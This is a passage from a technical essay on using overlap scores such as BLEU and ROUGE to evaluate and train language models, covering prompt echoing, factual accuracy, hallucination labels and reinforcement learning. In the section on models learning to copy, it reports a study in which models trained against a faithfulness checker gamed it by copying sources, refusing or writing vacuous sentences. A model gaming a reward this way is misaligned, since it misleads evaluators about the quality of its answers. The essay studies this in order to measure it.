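Outright copying is much rarer. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues (2026) counted how often small chat models begin a response by repeating at least 40% of the prompt's tokens, in order, without being told to. They used two sets of 384 prompts. For one, they kept model-written texts that made the same model echo at least once in ten tries. For the other, they fed a model's answer back to it as a new prompt ten times and kept the last answer. The table gives the share of responses that began with an echo at temperatures 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the model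 samples tokens in proportion to their probability, and at temperature 0, it always takes the most probable one.

| Model | Selected prompts, temperature 1 | Selected prompts, temperature 0 | Fed-back answers, temperature 1 | Fed-back answers, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.08% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.52% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.05% | 0.26% | 1.13% | 3.65% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1.03% | 2.34% | 8.95% | 9.11% |
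| OLMo-2 13B | 0.38% | 1.04% | 0.29% | 1.56% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.63% | 5.73% | 2.27% | 12.50% |

Both sets of prompts are unusually likely to provoke echoes, so rates in normal use are presumably lower. Okulska and colleagues point out that those rates can't be estimated from this table. The definition also misses responses that quote the question later in their text.

Starting an echo seems harder than continuing one. On 128 prompts that had produced no echo, Okulska and colleagues forced the response to begin with the prompt's first five tokens. Gemma and Qwen then kept copying the prompt in about 40% of responses. Switching off 16 attention heads that search earlier text for a pattern to continue cut Gemma's echo rate on the original prompts from 5.0% to zero. Switching off 16 random heads cut it only to 4.7%.

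Copying is far more common in the working that reasoning models write before they answer. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, gave seven such models arithmetic problems buried in thousands of words of irrelevant description. Their measure generalises the echo ratio to n-grams:

$$\text{overlap}_n=\frac{\text{n-grams in the working that also occur in the prompt}}{\text{n-grams in the working}}$$

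With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the 3-gram overlap ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. With 64,000 tokens, it was 29.7% for Claude and 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus. Some of that increase is due to chance, because a longer prompt contains more 3-grams to match. Chance can't explain much of the 10-gram overlap, which reached 52.7% for Qwen3.5-9B.

Heavy copying went with wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 55% to 64% of the problems when less than 40% of its 10-grams came from a 64,000-token prompt. Above that level, its accuracy fell to 11% and eventually to zero, while its working grew from about 21,000 tokens to more than 58,000. The pattern held among problems that needed similar numbers of steps, so the number of steps doesn't explain it. But copying may be a result of the model losing track of the solution, rather than the cause of its wrong answers. When DeepSeek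 was right, its working also overlapped more with the sentences needed for the solution and less with the filler.

### Restatement that helps

Repeating the question can improve a model's reasoning. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that three open reasoning models started by restating the problem in 71% to 86% of their attempts at school mathematics problems. Inserting a restatement into failed attempts raised accuracy by 7.9 to 10.4 points for two reasoning models, but not for a base model without reasoning training. Hao and colleagues suggest that the restatement brings the model's attention back to the details of the problem.

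That benefit is irrelevant to scoring the final answer. An evaluator should remove the working before computing BLEU or ROUGE. Otherwise, the score will include credit for a restatement the user may never read.

Restating the question in the answer helps when the answer has to stand alone, as in an email or a spoken reply. It also helps when the question has several parts or could mean several things. "Eight, 1932" answers the bridge question completely, but only for someone who remembers what was asked and in what order. If a user asks how long it takes to get from London to New York, "a direct flight from London to New York takes about eight hours" reuses most of the question but makes clear that the figure leaves out connections and the trip to the airport. A restatement is padding if it would be clear without it what the response refers to.

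### Tests to run

The easiest test is to score the prompt itself against the reference, once as it stands and once repeated to the length of a typical response, and count the prompts on which the copy beats a real response. Outside tasks such as proofreading, this should almost never happen, because users rarely want their own prompt returned. For the unrelated-answer baseline, the evaluator can score each response against the reference for a different prompt, which measures the overlap that comes from common words and shared style.

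A more direct test removes the prompt's n-grams from both texts before counting. If X is the set of n-grams in the prompt, ROUGE-N becomes

$$F_1=\frac{2\sum_{g\notin X}\min(\text{count of } g \text{ in response},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in reference})}{\sum_{g\notin X}\text{count of } g \text{ in response}+\sum_{g\notin X}\text{count of } g \text{ in reference}}$$

In the example about leaves, this leaves "because trees stop making chlorophyll" of the reference.

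| Response | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-1 F1 without prompt words |
|---|---|---|
| leaves change color in autumn because chlorophyll breaks down | 0.737 | 0.444 |
| chlorophyll breaks down and other pigments become visible | 0.111 | 0.154 |
| leaves change color in autumn because chlorophyll breaks down and other pigments become visible | 0.583 | 0.286 |
| why do leaves change color in autumn | 0.588 | 0 |

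The copied question drops from second place to last. Restating the question still raises the pigment answer's score from 0.154 to 0.286, but the whole increase comes from the word "because", which is in the reference and not in the prompt.

For bigrams and longer sequences, the program should leave the text intact and not count n-grams repeated from the prompt, since deleting words would create n-grams that weren't in the original text. BLEU's brevity penalty should use the number of words left after excluding those repeated from the prompt. Otherwise, repeating the question could make a short response long enough to avoid the penalty.

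Removing words repeated from the prompt causes errors when the prompt contains the answer. For "Which is larger, Jupiter or Saturn?", it deletes "Jupiter", the correct answer. Removal is mostly safe for translation requests, but not for multiple-choice questions, editing or summarising. If a score's agreement with human preference hardly changes after removal, echoing wasn't responsible for that agreement. A large drop is harder to interpret, and the evaluator should check whether it is concentrated in tasks where the answer has to repeat the prompt.

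Matching avoids that problem because it doesn't change the score. The evaluator reports the agreement rate separately for pairs in which the preferred response repeated more of the prompt, pairs in which it repeated less, and pairs whose echo ratios are close, for example within 0.05 of each other. The two responses in each pair should also be similar in length, because an apparent effect of echoing can be due to length, as it may have been for FsfairX.

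Where matching on both would leave too few pairs, the regression from the previous section can take a third term:

$$P(\text{first response preferred})=\text{logistic}\big(\beta\,\Delta\text{score}+\phi\,\Delta\text{length}+\omega\,\Delta\text{echo ratio}\big)$$

If β stays clearly positive, the score predicts human preference beyond what length and repeated words can explain. The sign of ω shows whether people prefer responses that repeat words from the prompt. We need to know this before we can call it a bias when the score is higher for such responses.

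## Testing overlap scores against factual accuracy

A false statement often differs from a true one by a single word, so a response can match nearly every word of a correct reference and still be wrong. The table compares six responses with the reference from the first section, "the bridge opened in 1932 and carries eight lanes", which is assumed to be correct.

| Response | True? | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU |
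|---|---|---|---|
| the bridge opened in 1942 and carries eight lanes | No | 0.889 | 0.597 |
| the bridge opened during 1932 and carries eight lanes | Yes | 0.889 | 0.597 |
| the bridge opened in 1932 and carries six lanes | No | 0.889 | 0.751 |
| the bridge opened in 1932 and no longer carries eight lanes | No | 0.900 | 0.588 |
| the bridge opened and carries eight lanes | Yes, but without the year | 0.875 | 0.447 |
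| eight lanes of traffic have crossed it since 1932 | Yes | 0.222 | 0 |

The response with the wrong year gets a ROUGE-L of 0.889 and a BLEU of 0.597. The last response, which is true and complete, gets a ROUGE-L of 0.222 and a BLEU of 0 (0.191 with the smoothing from the first section). Both scores give every word the same weight, so replacing "in" with "during" lowers them exactly as much as replacing 1932 with 1942. BLEU falls less for the wrong number of lanes than for the wrong year, but only because "six" is near the end of the sentence and belongs to fewer n-grams. The response with "no longer" reverses the claim about the lanes, yet it has the highest ROUGE-L in the table.

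Leaving out the year the bridge opened lowers both BLEU and ROUGE-L scores more than giving the wrong year. A model without the correct date therefore scores higher if it guesses.

Dates, names, numbers and negations make up a small share of most texts, so getting one wrong changes an overlap score only slightly, and the change shrinks as the text gets longer. In a 300-word response with a 300-word reference, one wrong year lowers ROUGE-1 F1 by about 0.003 and an otherwise perfect BLEU score by less than 0.01. Rephrasing a single sentence easily lowers either score more.

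### Overlap with reference summaries

Most of the early evidence comes from news summarisation. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues used 500 BBC articles, each with a journalist's one-sentence summary and summaries from four systems. Three annotators marked every part of each summary that the article didn't support. More than 70% of the summaries contained unsupported material.

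One of the articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A system summarised it by saying that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor, which gets his party, his first name and the result wrong. The summary's ROUGE-1 was 45.7 out of 100, well above the system's average of 30.0. A correct summary of the same article scored higher, at 66.7, and the system with the highest average ROUGE also wrote the most faithful summaries. For individual summaries, however, ROUGE scores correlated less strongly with faithfulness and accuracy than did scores from models that test whether the article implies the summary.

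A summary can be accurate without being faithful to its source. The journalist's summary of the same article dated the election to 2016, which is true but appears nowhere in the article. A system that supplies that date gets a higher ROUGE score because the date is in the reference, while an annotator checking faithfulness has to mark the date as unsupported. But over 90% of the information that systems added from outside the source article was wrong.

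Later in 2020, *GO FIGURE* reported correlations between automatic scores and the number of factual errors annotators found in 250 news summaries and 250 summaries of chat conversations. A useful score should fall as errors increase, giving a clearly negative correlation. For ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, the correlation was 0.07 on news and 0.01 on conversations. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-3 had negative correlations, but no stronger than −0.12. With 250 summaries, the margin of error is also about 0.12, so the data are consistent with either a very weak relationship or none.

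*FEQA* (2020) tested ROUGE against the reference and ROUGE against the source separately. On CNN/Daily Mail, a news dataset whose summaries stay close to the article's wording, ROUGE against the reference correlated weakly with faithfulness, and less than ROUGE against the source did. On the BBC articles, whose summaries use more words that aren't in the article, ROUGE against the reference had no significant correlation with faithfulness.

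*FEQA* proposed a replacement metric of the same name, which generates questions from a summary and checks whether the article gives the same answers. In that paper, the metric had the highest correlation with human judgement on both datasets. In *GO FIGURE*, its correlation with errors on BBC summaries was 0.04, when it should be negative. Metrics built for factual accuracy can evidently fail on new data too, so evaluators who replace ROUGE still have to test the replacement.

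### ROUGE labels for wrong answers

A hallucination detector is a program that flags answers likely to be false, usually from signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote them. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are false, and many have used ROUGE to label them. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines the usual rule, which counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L F1 with the reference reaches 0.3.

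The rule penalises correct answers for being long. If an answer has c words and contains all m words of the reference in order, then

$$F_1=\frac{2m}{c+m}\ge 0.3\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c\le 5.67\,m$$

Suppose the question is when a bridge opened and the reference answer is "1932". "It opened in 1932" scores 0.4 and counts as correct. "The bridge opened to traffic in 1932" is also true, but it scores 0.25 and counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "19 March 1932", the false answer "12 March 1932" scores 0.667 and counts as correct.

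*The Illusion of Progress* tested detectors on three sets of factual questions, with answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. It labelled every answer twice, once with the ROUGE rule and once with GPT-4o mini as a judge. The table gives each detector's AUROC, averaged over the three sets. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing scores 0.5. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer was under the model that generated it. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across ten sampled answers, and Eigenscore and eRank measure the spread of the model's internal activations.

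| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge's labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

The best detector depended on which labels were used. With ROUGE labels, eRank was best for Llama and Eigenscore for Mistral, but with the judge's labels semantic entropy was best for both. The largest drop was for perplexity on one of Mistral's question sets, from 0.852 with ROUGE labels to 0.584 with the judge's. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that figure is relative to the lower value; relative to the starting value, the drop is 31.5%. Perplexity's margin over chance fell by about three quarters.

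Length explains much of this. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Because the ROUGE rule marks long answers as false, a detector that mostly measured length looked accurate. But length was also a real signal, since answers the judge considered false tended to be longer. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of the ten sampled answers alone gave an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, measured against the judge's labels. Semantic entropy was only slightly better, at 0.773 and 0.732.

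Three people also checked 200 of Mistral's answers. Their agreement score was 0.723 with the judge and 0.142 with the ROUGE rule. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so 0.142 greatly understates how often ROUGE labels are right in general.

When used to rank answers without the cut-off, ROUGE agreed with the judge's labels more closely than BLEU, BERTScore or two metrics built for factual consistency did. Its AUROC was 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral, compared with 0.624 and 0.682 for BLEU. The references were short and consisted mostly of the fact, so matching their words came close to matching the fact. An evaluator with short, specific references can use ROUGE as a rough check of correctness, but should set the cut-off from hand-labelled examples instead of reusing 0.3.

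Some benchmarks make word overlap look much better than this. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) measured how many words answers shared with references, giving rare words more weight. This measure had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the false answers, but only about 0.50, or chance level, on two datasets where models answered freely and their answers were labeled afterwards. Weighting rare words such as "1932" more heavily therefore didn't solve the problem.

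On RAGTruth, one of those two datasets, none of the 22 detection methods that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested did significantly better than chance. On the other, HaluBench, two classifiers trained on the model's internal activations reached about 0.91, so there was a usable signal that word overlap missed. Errors planted by a model are evidently easier to catch than natural ones, and a score that passes only tests with planted errors may be useless on real answers.

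### Better factual accuracy after training on BLEU

Despite these results, Chang and colleagues found that a model trained on BLEU scored at least as well on factuality as one trained on a reward model. They compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one trained on BLEU, one on a reward model, and one to imitate the reference answers directly. The BLEU version had the highest factuality scores on LongFact, a set of questions that call for many facts, and on questions from the forum AskHistorians. On FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time, it was level with the reward-model version.

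The scores came from VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer introduced in 2024. A language model extracts the checkable claims from a response, and the program searches the web for evidence and decides whether the evidence supports each claim. If S of a response's N claims have support, and K is the median number of claims for that dataset, then

$$P=\frac{S}{N},\qquad R=\min\!\Big(\frac{S}{K},1\Big),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

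The recall term prevents a model from getting a perfect score with one safe sentence, but it also rewards saying more. With K = 20, a response with 10 claims, all supported, scores 0.667, while one with 18 supported claims and six unsupported ones scores 0.818. A higher F1@K can therefore come from more claims, a larger share of supported claims, or both, and reporting P and S separately would show which.

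Chang and colleagues point out that VeriScore also doesn't check whether the response answers the question. One of their examples asks how many Chinese paddlefish are left in the wild. The BLEU-trained model gives some history and concludes that there are none. A response that correctly described the fish, its river and the causes of its decline could score just as well without giving a number.

The most likely reason for this result is that strong references contain facts, and responses earn credit for matching them. There is usually one right year and many wrong ones, so a response with the right year is much more likely to match the reference. A correct word in the middle of a matching passage can complete as many as ten n-grams (one unigram, two bigrams, three trigrams and four 4-grams). In the world-population example from the section on human preference, the response that people rejected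 gave 6.955 billion, which matched nothing, while the preferred response matched the reference's 6.1.

Using overlap scores to pick the accurate response works best when the responses have similar wording, as they often do when one model writes them all. If two responses differ only in the year, the one with the correct year will score higher, provided that the reference is right. The failure described at the start of this section occurs only when a true response is worded very differently from the reference and a false one is worded similarly to it.

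Facts in the references can't fully explain the result, because the version trained by imitation had the same references and did worse. One possibility is that imitation trains a model to state facts it has never learned, which may teach it to make up similar ones. Reinforcement learning only makes the model more likely to write what it already writes in some of its attempts. Chang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. It could be tested directly by putting wrong dates in some of the references and measuring how often each version repeats them.

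### Overlap with a source document

Overlap with a source differs from overlap with a reference summary, and it can only be evidence that a summary is faithful to that source. *SEAHORSE* (Clark and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of 96,645 summaries in six languages. Human raters judged, among other things, whether the article supported everything in the summary. They worked without a reference summary, and none of their ratings measured whether the summary was true.

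ROUGE-L between the article and the summary had a correlation of only 0.13 with these ratings and an AUROC of 0.55. A model trained to test whether one text implies another had a correlation of 0.43, and one trained on the dataset's own ratings reached 0.59. Gehrmann compares these results with those of language-model judges, whose correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.50. Even the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 fell within this range.

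The comparison isn't exact, because Gehrmann ran the judges on only 7,793 of the 18,330 test summaries. It may also make the judges look worse than they are, since they agreed with the human label on 70% to 74% of summaries, and two human raters agreed with each other on 73%. Some of the trained model's lead could come from learning the habits of this group of raters. These caveats don't strengthen the case for ROUGE-L, which is far behind everything else.

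Clark and colleagues found the same result when they tested ROUGE-L on TRUE, a collection of 11 older datasets labeled for factual consistency. Its AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.63 across the datasets. One dataset, FRANK, comes from *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), for which annotators classified the errors in every sentence of 2,250 summaries. ROUGE-L had an AUROC of 0.55 on FRANK, 0.57 on SummEval (a set of summaries from 16 systems) and 0.53 on the annotations by Maynez and colleagues. The model trained on *SEAHORSE* scored 0.94, 0.87 and 0.83 on the same three datasets.

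Long copied passages are a better sign of faithfulness than scattered shared words. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto measured coverage, the share of a summary's words that occur in the article, and density, the average length of the passages copied from it. On SummEval, density correlated with human ratings of faithfulness about as well as DAE and better than FactCC, both models trained to detect unsupported statements.

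Both trained models' scores correlated more strongly with density than with the human ratings. FactCC's correlation was 0.59 with density and 0.36 with the ratings, and DAE's was 0.76 with density and 0.38 with the ratings. Durmus and colleagues then checked how often each measure ranked two systems in the same order as people did. They repeated the test with only systems that copied little and had faithfulness ratings above 4.5 out of 5.

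| Measure | All pairs of systems | Pairs of faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Model trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

All four existing measures did worse than chance on the second group. Those systems had very similar human ratings, so their order may be partly noise, but noise would pull the figures towards 50%, not below it. The measures probably favoured whichever system copied more, even when it was slightly less faithful. Durmus and colleagues trained the new model in the last row with a penalty whenever its internal representation could be used to predict density. It did better on both groups, so a scorer can detect faithfulness without relying so heavily on copying.

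The ratings in *SEAHORSE* also favour copying. Raters judged 71% of the summaries from PaLM, a large Google model given a single example, to be fully supported by the article, the highest rate of any system. PaLM also copied the most. In 14% of its summaries, the opening fifth matched the start of the article word for word. A version of PaLM trained for summarisation produced slightly fewer fully supported summaries (69%), but 71% of its summaries captured the main ideas, compared with 57% for the single-example version. Only 54% of the human-written references were fully supported. The raters were right to mark copied text as supported, but a good summary also has to capture the main ideas.

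### When models learn to copy

The gap between copied and original sentences is large. In RAGTruth, human annotators found 12.2% of models' own sentences unsupported by the source but only 1.9% of copied ones, according to Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They study systems that answer questions from retrieved passages, where the usual measure of faithfulness is the share of sentences that a checking model finds supported. If the model copies a share ρ of its sentences, and the support rates for copied and original sentences are s_c and s_a, the measure is

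$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a)$$

Using the human figures for support, raising ρ from 40% to 70% increases R from 91.9% to 95.0%, even though none of the model's own sentences is more reliable.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to maximise R using GRPO alone, GRPO with a penalty for departing from the starting model, GRPO with a penalty for copying, and DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. The table shows the results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. A vacuous sentence is one that the checker would accept given only the question, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The last column shows how often answers contained the expected short answers.

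| Training | Supported sentences | Words per answer | Copied words | Refusals | Vacuous sentences | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO, penalty for departing from the starting model | 92.3% | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% | 41.8% |
| GRPO, penalty for copying | 92.0% | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% | 20.2% |
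| DPO | 94.6% | 55.7 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% | 41.8% |

Every method raised measured faithfulness and lowered the share of expected answers. Plain GRPO produced 14-word answers that were mostly copied. The penalty for copying reduced it as intended, but the model then refused nearly two thirds of the questions, and two thirds of its sentences were vacuous. Writing vacuous sentences exploits the same weakness as repeating the question, since the prompt already guarantees most of their content.

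The checker in this study is a trained model, so the failure isn't limited to scores that count words. A score based on overlap with the passages would be even easier to exploit, because copying from them raises it by definition, whereas a sentence still has to pass the checker.

Pham and colleagues propose giving credit only to sentences that are original, supported and not vacuous, and comparing individual sentences rather than whole answers during training. Across four models and five sets of questions, this lowered the error rate of original sentences by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported original sentences by 46%. Even without training a model, an evaluator can use the same categories to report the support rate for original sentences separately, along with the shares of copied sentences, vacuous sentences and refusals.

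### Why agreement with people doesn't settle it

A scorer that agrees with human preference inherits any mistakes people make about facts. Take pairs in which one response is more accurate than the other. Let A be the share on which the scorer agrees with the person and H the share on which the person prefers the more accurate response. The scorer's own rate of choosing the more accurate response must then lie between

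$$|A+H-1|\quad\text{and}\quad 1-|A-H|$$

BLEU agreed with 74.2% of votes in the study by Chang and colleagues, but that figure alone doesn't establish how often BLEU scored the more accurate response higher. If voters chose the more accurate response 70% of the time (an invented figure), BLEU could have scored it higher anywhere from 44% to 96% of the time. If BLEU's disagreements with the voters were unrelated to accuracy, it would have done so 60% of the time.

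H is probably well below 100%. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo argued in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that overall preference ratings give too little weight to factual errors. They also found that people noticed fewer errors in responses written in an assertive tone. The second result is more worrying for evaluators because it means that asking people directly about accuracy doesn't fully remove the bias, so annotators also need evidence to check responses against.

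People may prefer answers that are less well supported. Pham and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, in which generative search engines with more precise citations copied more from their sources and seemed less useful to readers. The copying, rather than the accuracy, may have put readers off, but a score trained or selected to match their preferences could still favour the less reliable engine.

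More reliable answers don't necessarily get higher ratings either. The models that Pham and colleagues trained with their new method made far fewer unsupported claims in their own sentences, yet two language-model judges rated their answers about the same as those of models without that training. These ratings may not match human preference, and the judges compared whole answers, so style and completeness also counted. Still, someone who looked only at the ratings would have missed the drop in unsupported claims.

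### A test protocol

The evaluator should check the references first, for example by having an expert list the claims in 50 to 100 of them and look each one up. If 5% of the claims are wrong, no overlap score based on those references can be trusted to measure factual accuracy, and improving the references will help more than switching to a different score.

The next step uses small edits. For each of about 200 correct responses, an editor writes three variants:

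- a false one, with a single change to a date, number, name or negation
- a control, which changes a nearby word such as "in" without changing any fact
- a paraphrase, which keeps every fact but changes most of the wording

The useful result is the percentage of cases in which the paraphrase scores above the false variant, reported separately for each type of edit. A score that tracks factual accuracy should get close to 100%. BLEU and ROUGE will usually be near zero, as in the bridge example. The same test works for any proposed replacement. The gap between the control and the false variant shows whether a score responds to the changed fact or just to any edit. For BLEU, these two edits have to break the same number of n-grams, or the position of the changed word will affect the result.

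The evaluator needs natural responses from the model in question, ideally two or more for each prompt, because planted errors alone aren't enough, as the 0.98 on HaluEval showed. A checker who can't see the overlap scores splits each response into claims and compares them with independent evidence, such as an encyclopedia or official records. The references shouldn't serve as the evidence, because they can be wrong or omit facts that a response gets right. The checker labels each claim (supported, contradicted or undetermined) and records separately whether the response answered the question.

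At least two people should label part of the sample. Raters for *SEAHORSE* agreed only 73% of the time on whether the source supported a whole summary, and much of the disagreement probably came from summaries with several claims. Labels for single claims should be more consistent, but that needs checking too. A language model can do most of the labelling once its labels match people's on the part that both have labelled.

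The evaluator can then take pairs of responses to the same prompt in which one has a clearly higher share of supported claims, and compute how often that response gets the higher overlap score. The two responses in each pair should be similar in length and number of claims, since a response with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. About 400 pairs are enough here too. A rate near 50% means the score contains no usable information about accuracy for that model and task, however well it matches human preference. If the rate is clearly higher, the evaluator should check whether it stays high when the references are long, because a single wrong fact then affects the score least.

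## Training a language model on an overlap score

Reinforcement learning can train a language model on any score that a program can compute, even one without a usable derivative, such as BLEU. Changing one word of a response either makes BLEU jump or leaves it unchanged, so it gives ordinary training no gradient to use.

### From scores to an update

GRPO, introduced in the first section, compares each response with the others in its group. In a group of G responses, the advantage of response i, which has the score rᵢ, is

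$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},\qquad \bar r=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j$$

where σᵣ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the three answers to the bridge question from the first section form one group and smoothed BLEU supplies the scores. The last column adds the second reference, "it has eight lanes and opened in 1932".

| Response | Advantage, one reference | Advantage, two references |
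|---|---|---|
| the bridge opened in 1932 | +1.41 | +0.55 |
| it has eight lanes and dates from 1932 | −0.61 | +0.85 |
| the bridge did open and it does carry many lanes | −0.80 | −1.40 |

The update makes the only complete answer less probable when there is one reference, but more probable when there are two. With two references, it also makes the empty answer much less probable.

The update itself works on tokens. Let w be the probability that the new policy gives a token divided by the probability it had when the policy wrote the response. GRPO maximises

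$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\delta,1+\delta)\,A_i\big)$$

averaged over prompts, where |yᵢ| is the response's length in tokens. Raising w helps when the advantage is positive and hurts when it is negative. The clip function keeps w between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. If δ is 0.2, the objective stops rewarding an increase once a token in a good response has become 20% more probable. Many versions also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

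Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so when a response scores well overall, the update encourages "in" as much as "1932", along with any mistakes. Dividing by σᵣ also removes the size of the differences between scores, so 0.100, 0.101 and 0.102 give the same advantages as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. When all the responses are about equally good, differences in their BLEU scores come mostly from chance choices of wording, and GRPO scales these up as much as it would real differences in quality.

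### Early training on BLEU and ROUGE

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained models directly on BLEU and ROUGE-2. Until then, developers had mostly trained text generators to predict the next word of a human-written text, given the correct words before it. When generating text, the model has to continue from its own words, and its errors build up. The training objective also differed from the score developers used to judge its output.

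Ranzato and colleagues extended REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that makes a sampled text more probable in proportion to its reward. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible texts of 20 words, so a model that starts at random would practically never write one worth rewarding. They therefore started from a model trained by next-word prediction and moved gradually to reinforcement learning. The resulting model beat their baselines in summarisation, translation and image captioning. But they tested it with the same scores they had used to train it, so the gains don't establish that people would have found its texts better.

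Google used a similar method a year later for its translation service. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a reward called GLEU, designed because BLEU behaves badly on single sentences. GLEU pools all the n-grams from length 1 to 4 and takes the lower of precision and recall, which works out as

$$\text{GLEU}=\frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\max(\text{n-grams in response},\ \text{n-grams in reference})}$$

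The overlap score needs no smoothing, and it penalizes extra words as well as missing ones. For each sentence, the system sampled 15 translations and subtracted their average score from each translation's reward, as GRPO does, but without dividing by the standard deviation. The training objective also included a small next-word prediction term for stability.

Reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0 on an English-to-French development set. Much of that gain was possible without it. Adjusting the search for the most probable translation, so that it no longer favoured short outputs or skipped parts of the source, raised the original system's score to 31.4. With the same kind of adjustment, the system trained with reinforcement learning reached 32.2, only 0.8 points higher. Human raters saw no corresponding improvement.

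In 2017, Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained a summarization model on ROUGE alone. It got their highest ROUGE scores, but people found its summaries less readable than those from a model trained the ordinary way. Training on a mix of the two objectives fixed the readability problem.

In 2020, Choshen and colleagues questioned whether the reward caused the gains in translation. They argued that reinforcement learning mostly helps when the model is already close to producing the right translation, and that some gains may come from the model concentrating more probability on a few words, regardless of the reward. A study of overlap rewards therefore needs a control model trained with a meaningless reward.

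### Training on BLEU in 2025

Chang and colleagues included such a control when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on BLEU. They used the pretrained versions, which had not had their developers' final training for chat. Llama followed instructions poorly in that state, so they first trained it to imitate the references for all 50,000 prompts in the pool.

They ran each starting model on the pool, computed the BLEU of its answers against the Tulu3 references, and kept the 5,000 prompts with the lowest scores. They then trained the model on these prompts for one pass of 1,250 steps, with four prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. The comparison models trained on the same prompts, but one group used scores from the 8-billion-parameter reward model as rewards, another used random numbers between 0 and 1, and a third learned to imitate the references (supervised training).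 The table shows averages over four benchmarks, all judged by gpt-4.1-mini.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitation, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

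The random reward barely changed Qwen2.5-7B and made the 3B model worse, so the gains from BLEU come from the information in the score. Training with BLEU scored 1.3 points lower than training with the reward model on Qwen2.5-7B, 2.4 lower on the 3B model and 0.6 higher on Llama. Differences that small could easily reverse if the experiment were repeated. It is fair to say that BLEU worked about as well as this reward model for the 7B model and Llama, but slightly generous to say so for the 3B model.

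The judge's scores may be slightly biased towards BLEU. Both Qwen models wrote longer answers after training on BLEU than after training on the reward model, and language-model judges tend to rate longer answers higher.

The choice of prompts mattered a great deal when training on BLEU. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts and Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 45.3 after training on the prompts with the lowest BLEU, 40.7 on random prompts, 38.8 on prompts from the middle of the ranking and 33.4 on those with the highest BLEU, which is below the untrained model's 34.3. Training with the reward model was much less sensitive to the choice of prompts, and did equally well on prompts chosen by BLEU and on those where the reward model had scored the model's answers lowest.

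A likely reason is that the untrained model fails outright on many low-BLEU prompts. In one published example, it responds to a request for headlines about bio-energy with a programming exercise, partly in Korean. If only some responses in a group attempt the task, BLEU can separate them from the rest. On an easy prompt, all eight responses may be acceptable, and BLEU then mostly rewards accidental similarity to the reference. The close pairs that were a concern in section 2 are probably common on such prompts.

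### Imitating the same references

The row for 1,250 steps of imitation weakens the case for training on BLEU the most. Anyone who can compute a BLEU reward has references and can train the model to reproduce them directly. One pass of imitation did worse than BLEU on both Qwen models, but used far fewer updates. With as many steps as the BLEU run, imitation was 1.2 points ahead on the 7B model, 3.9 ahead on the 3B model and level on Llama.

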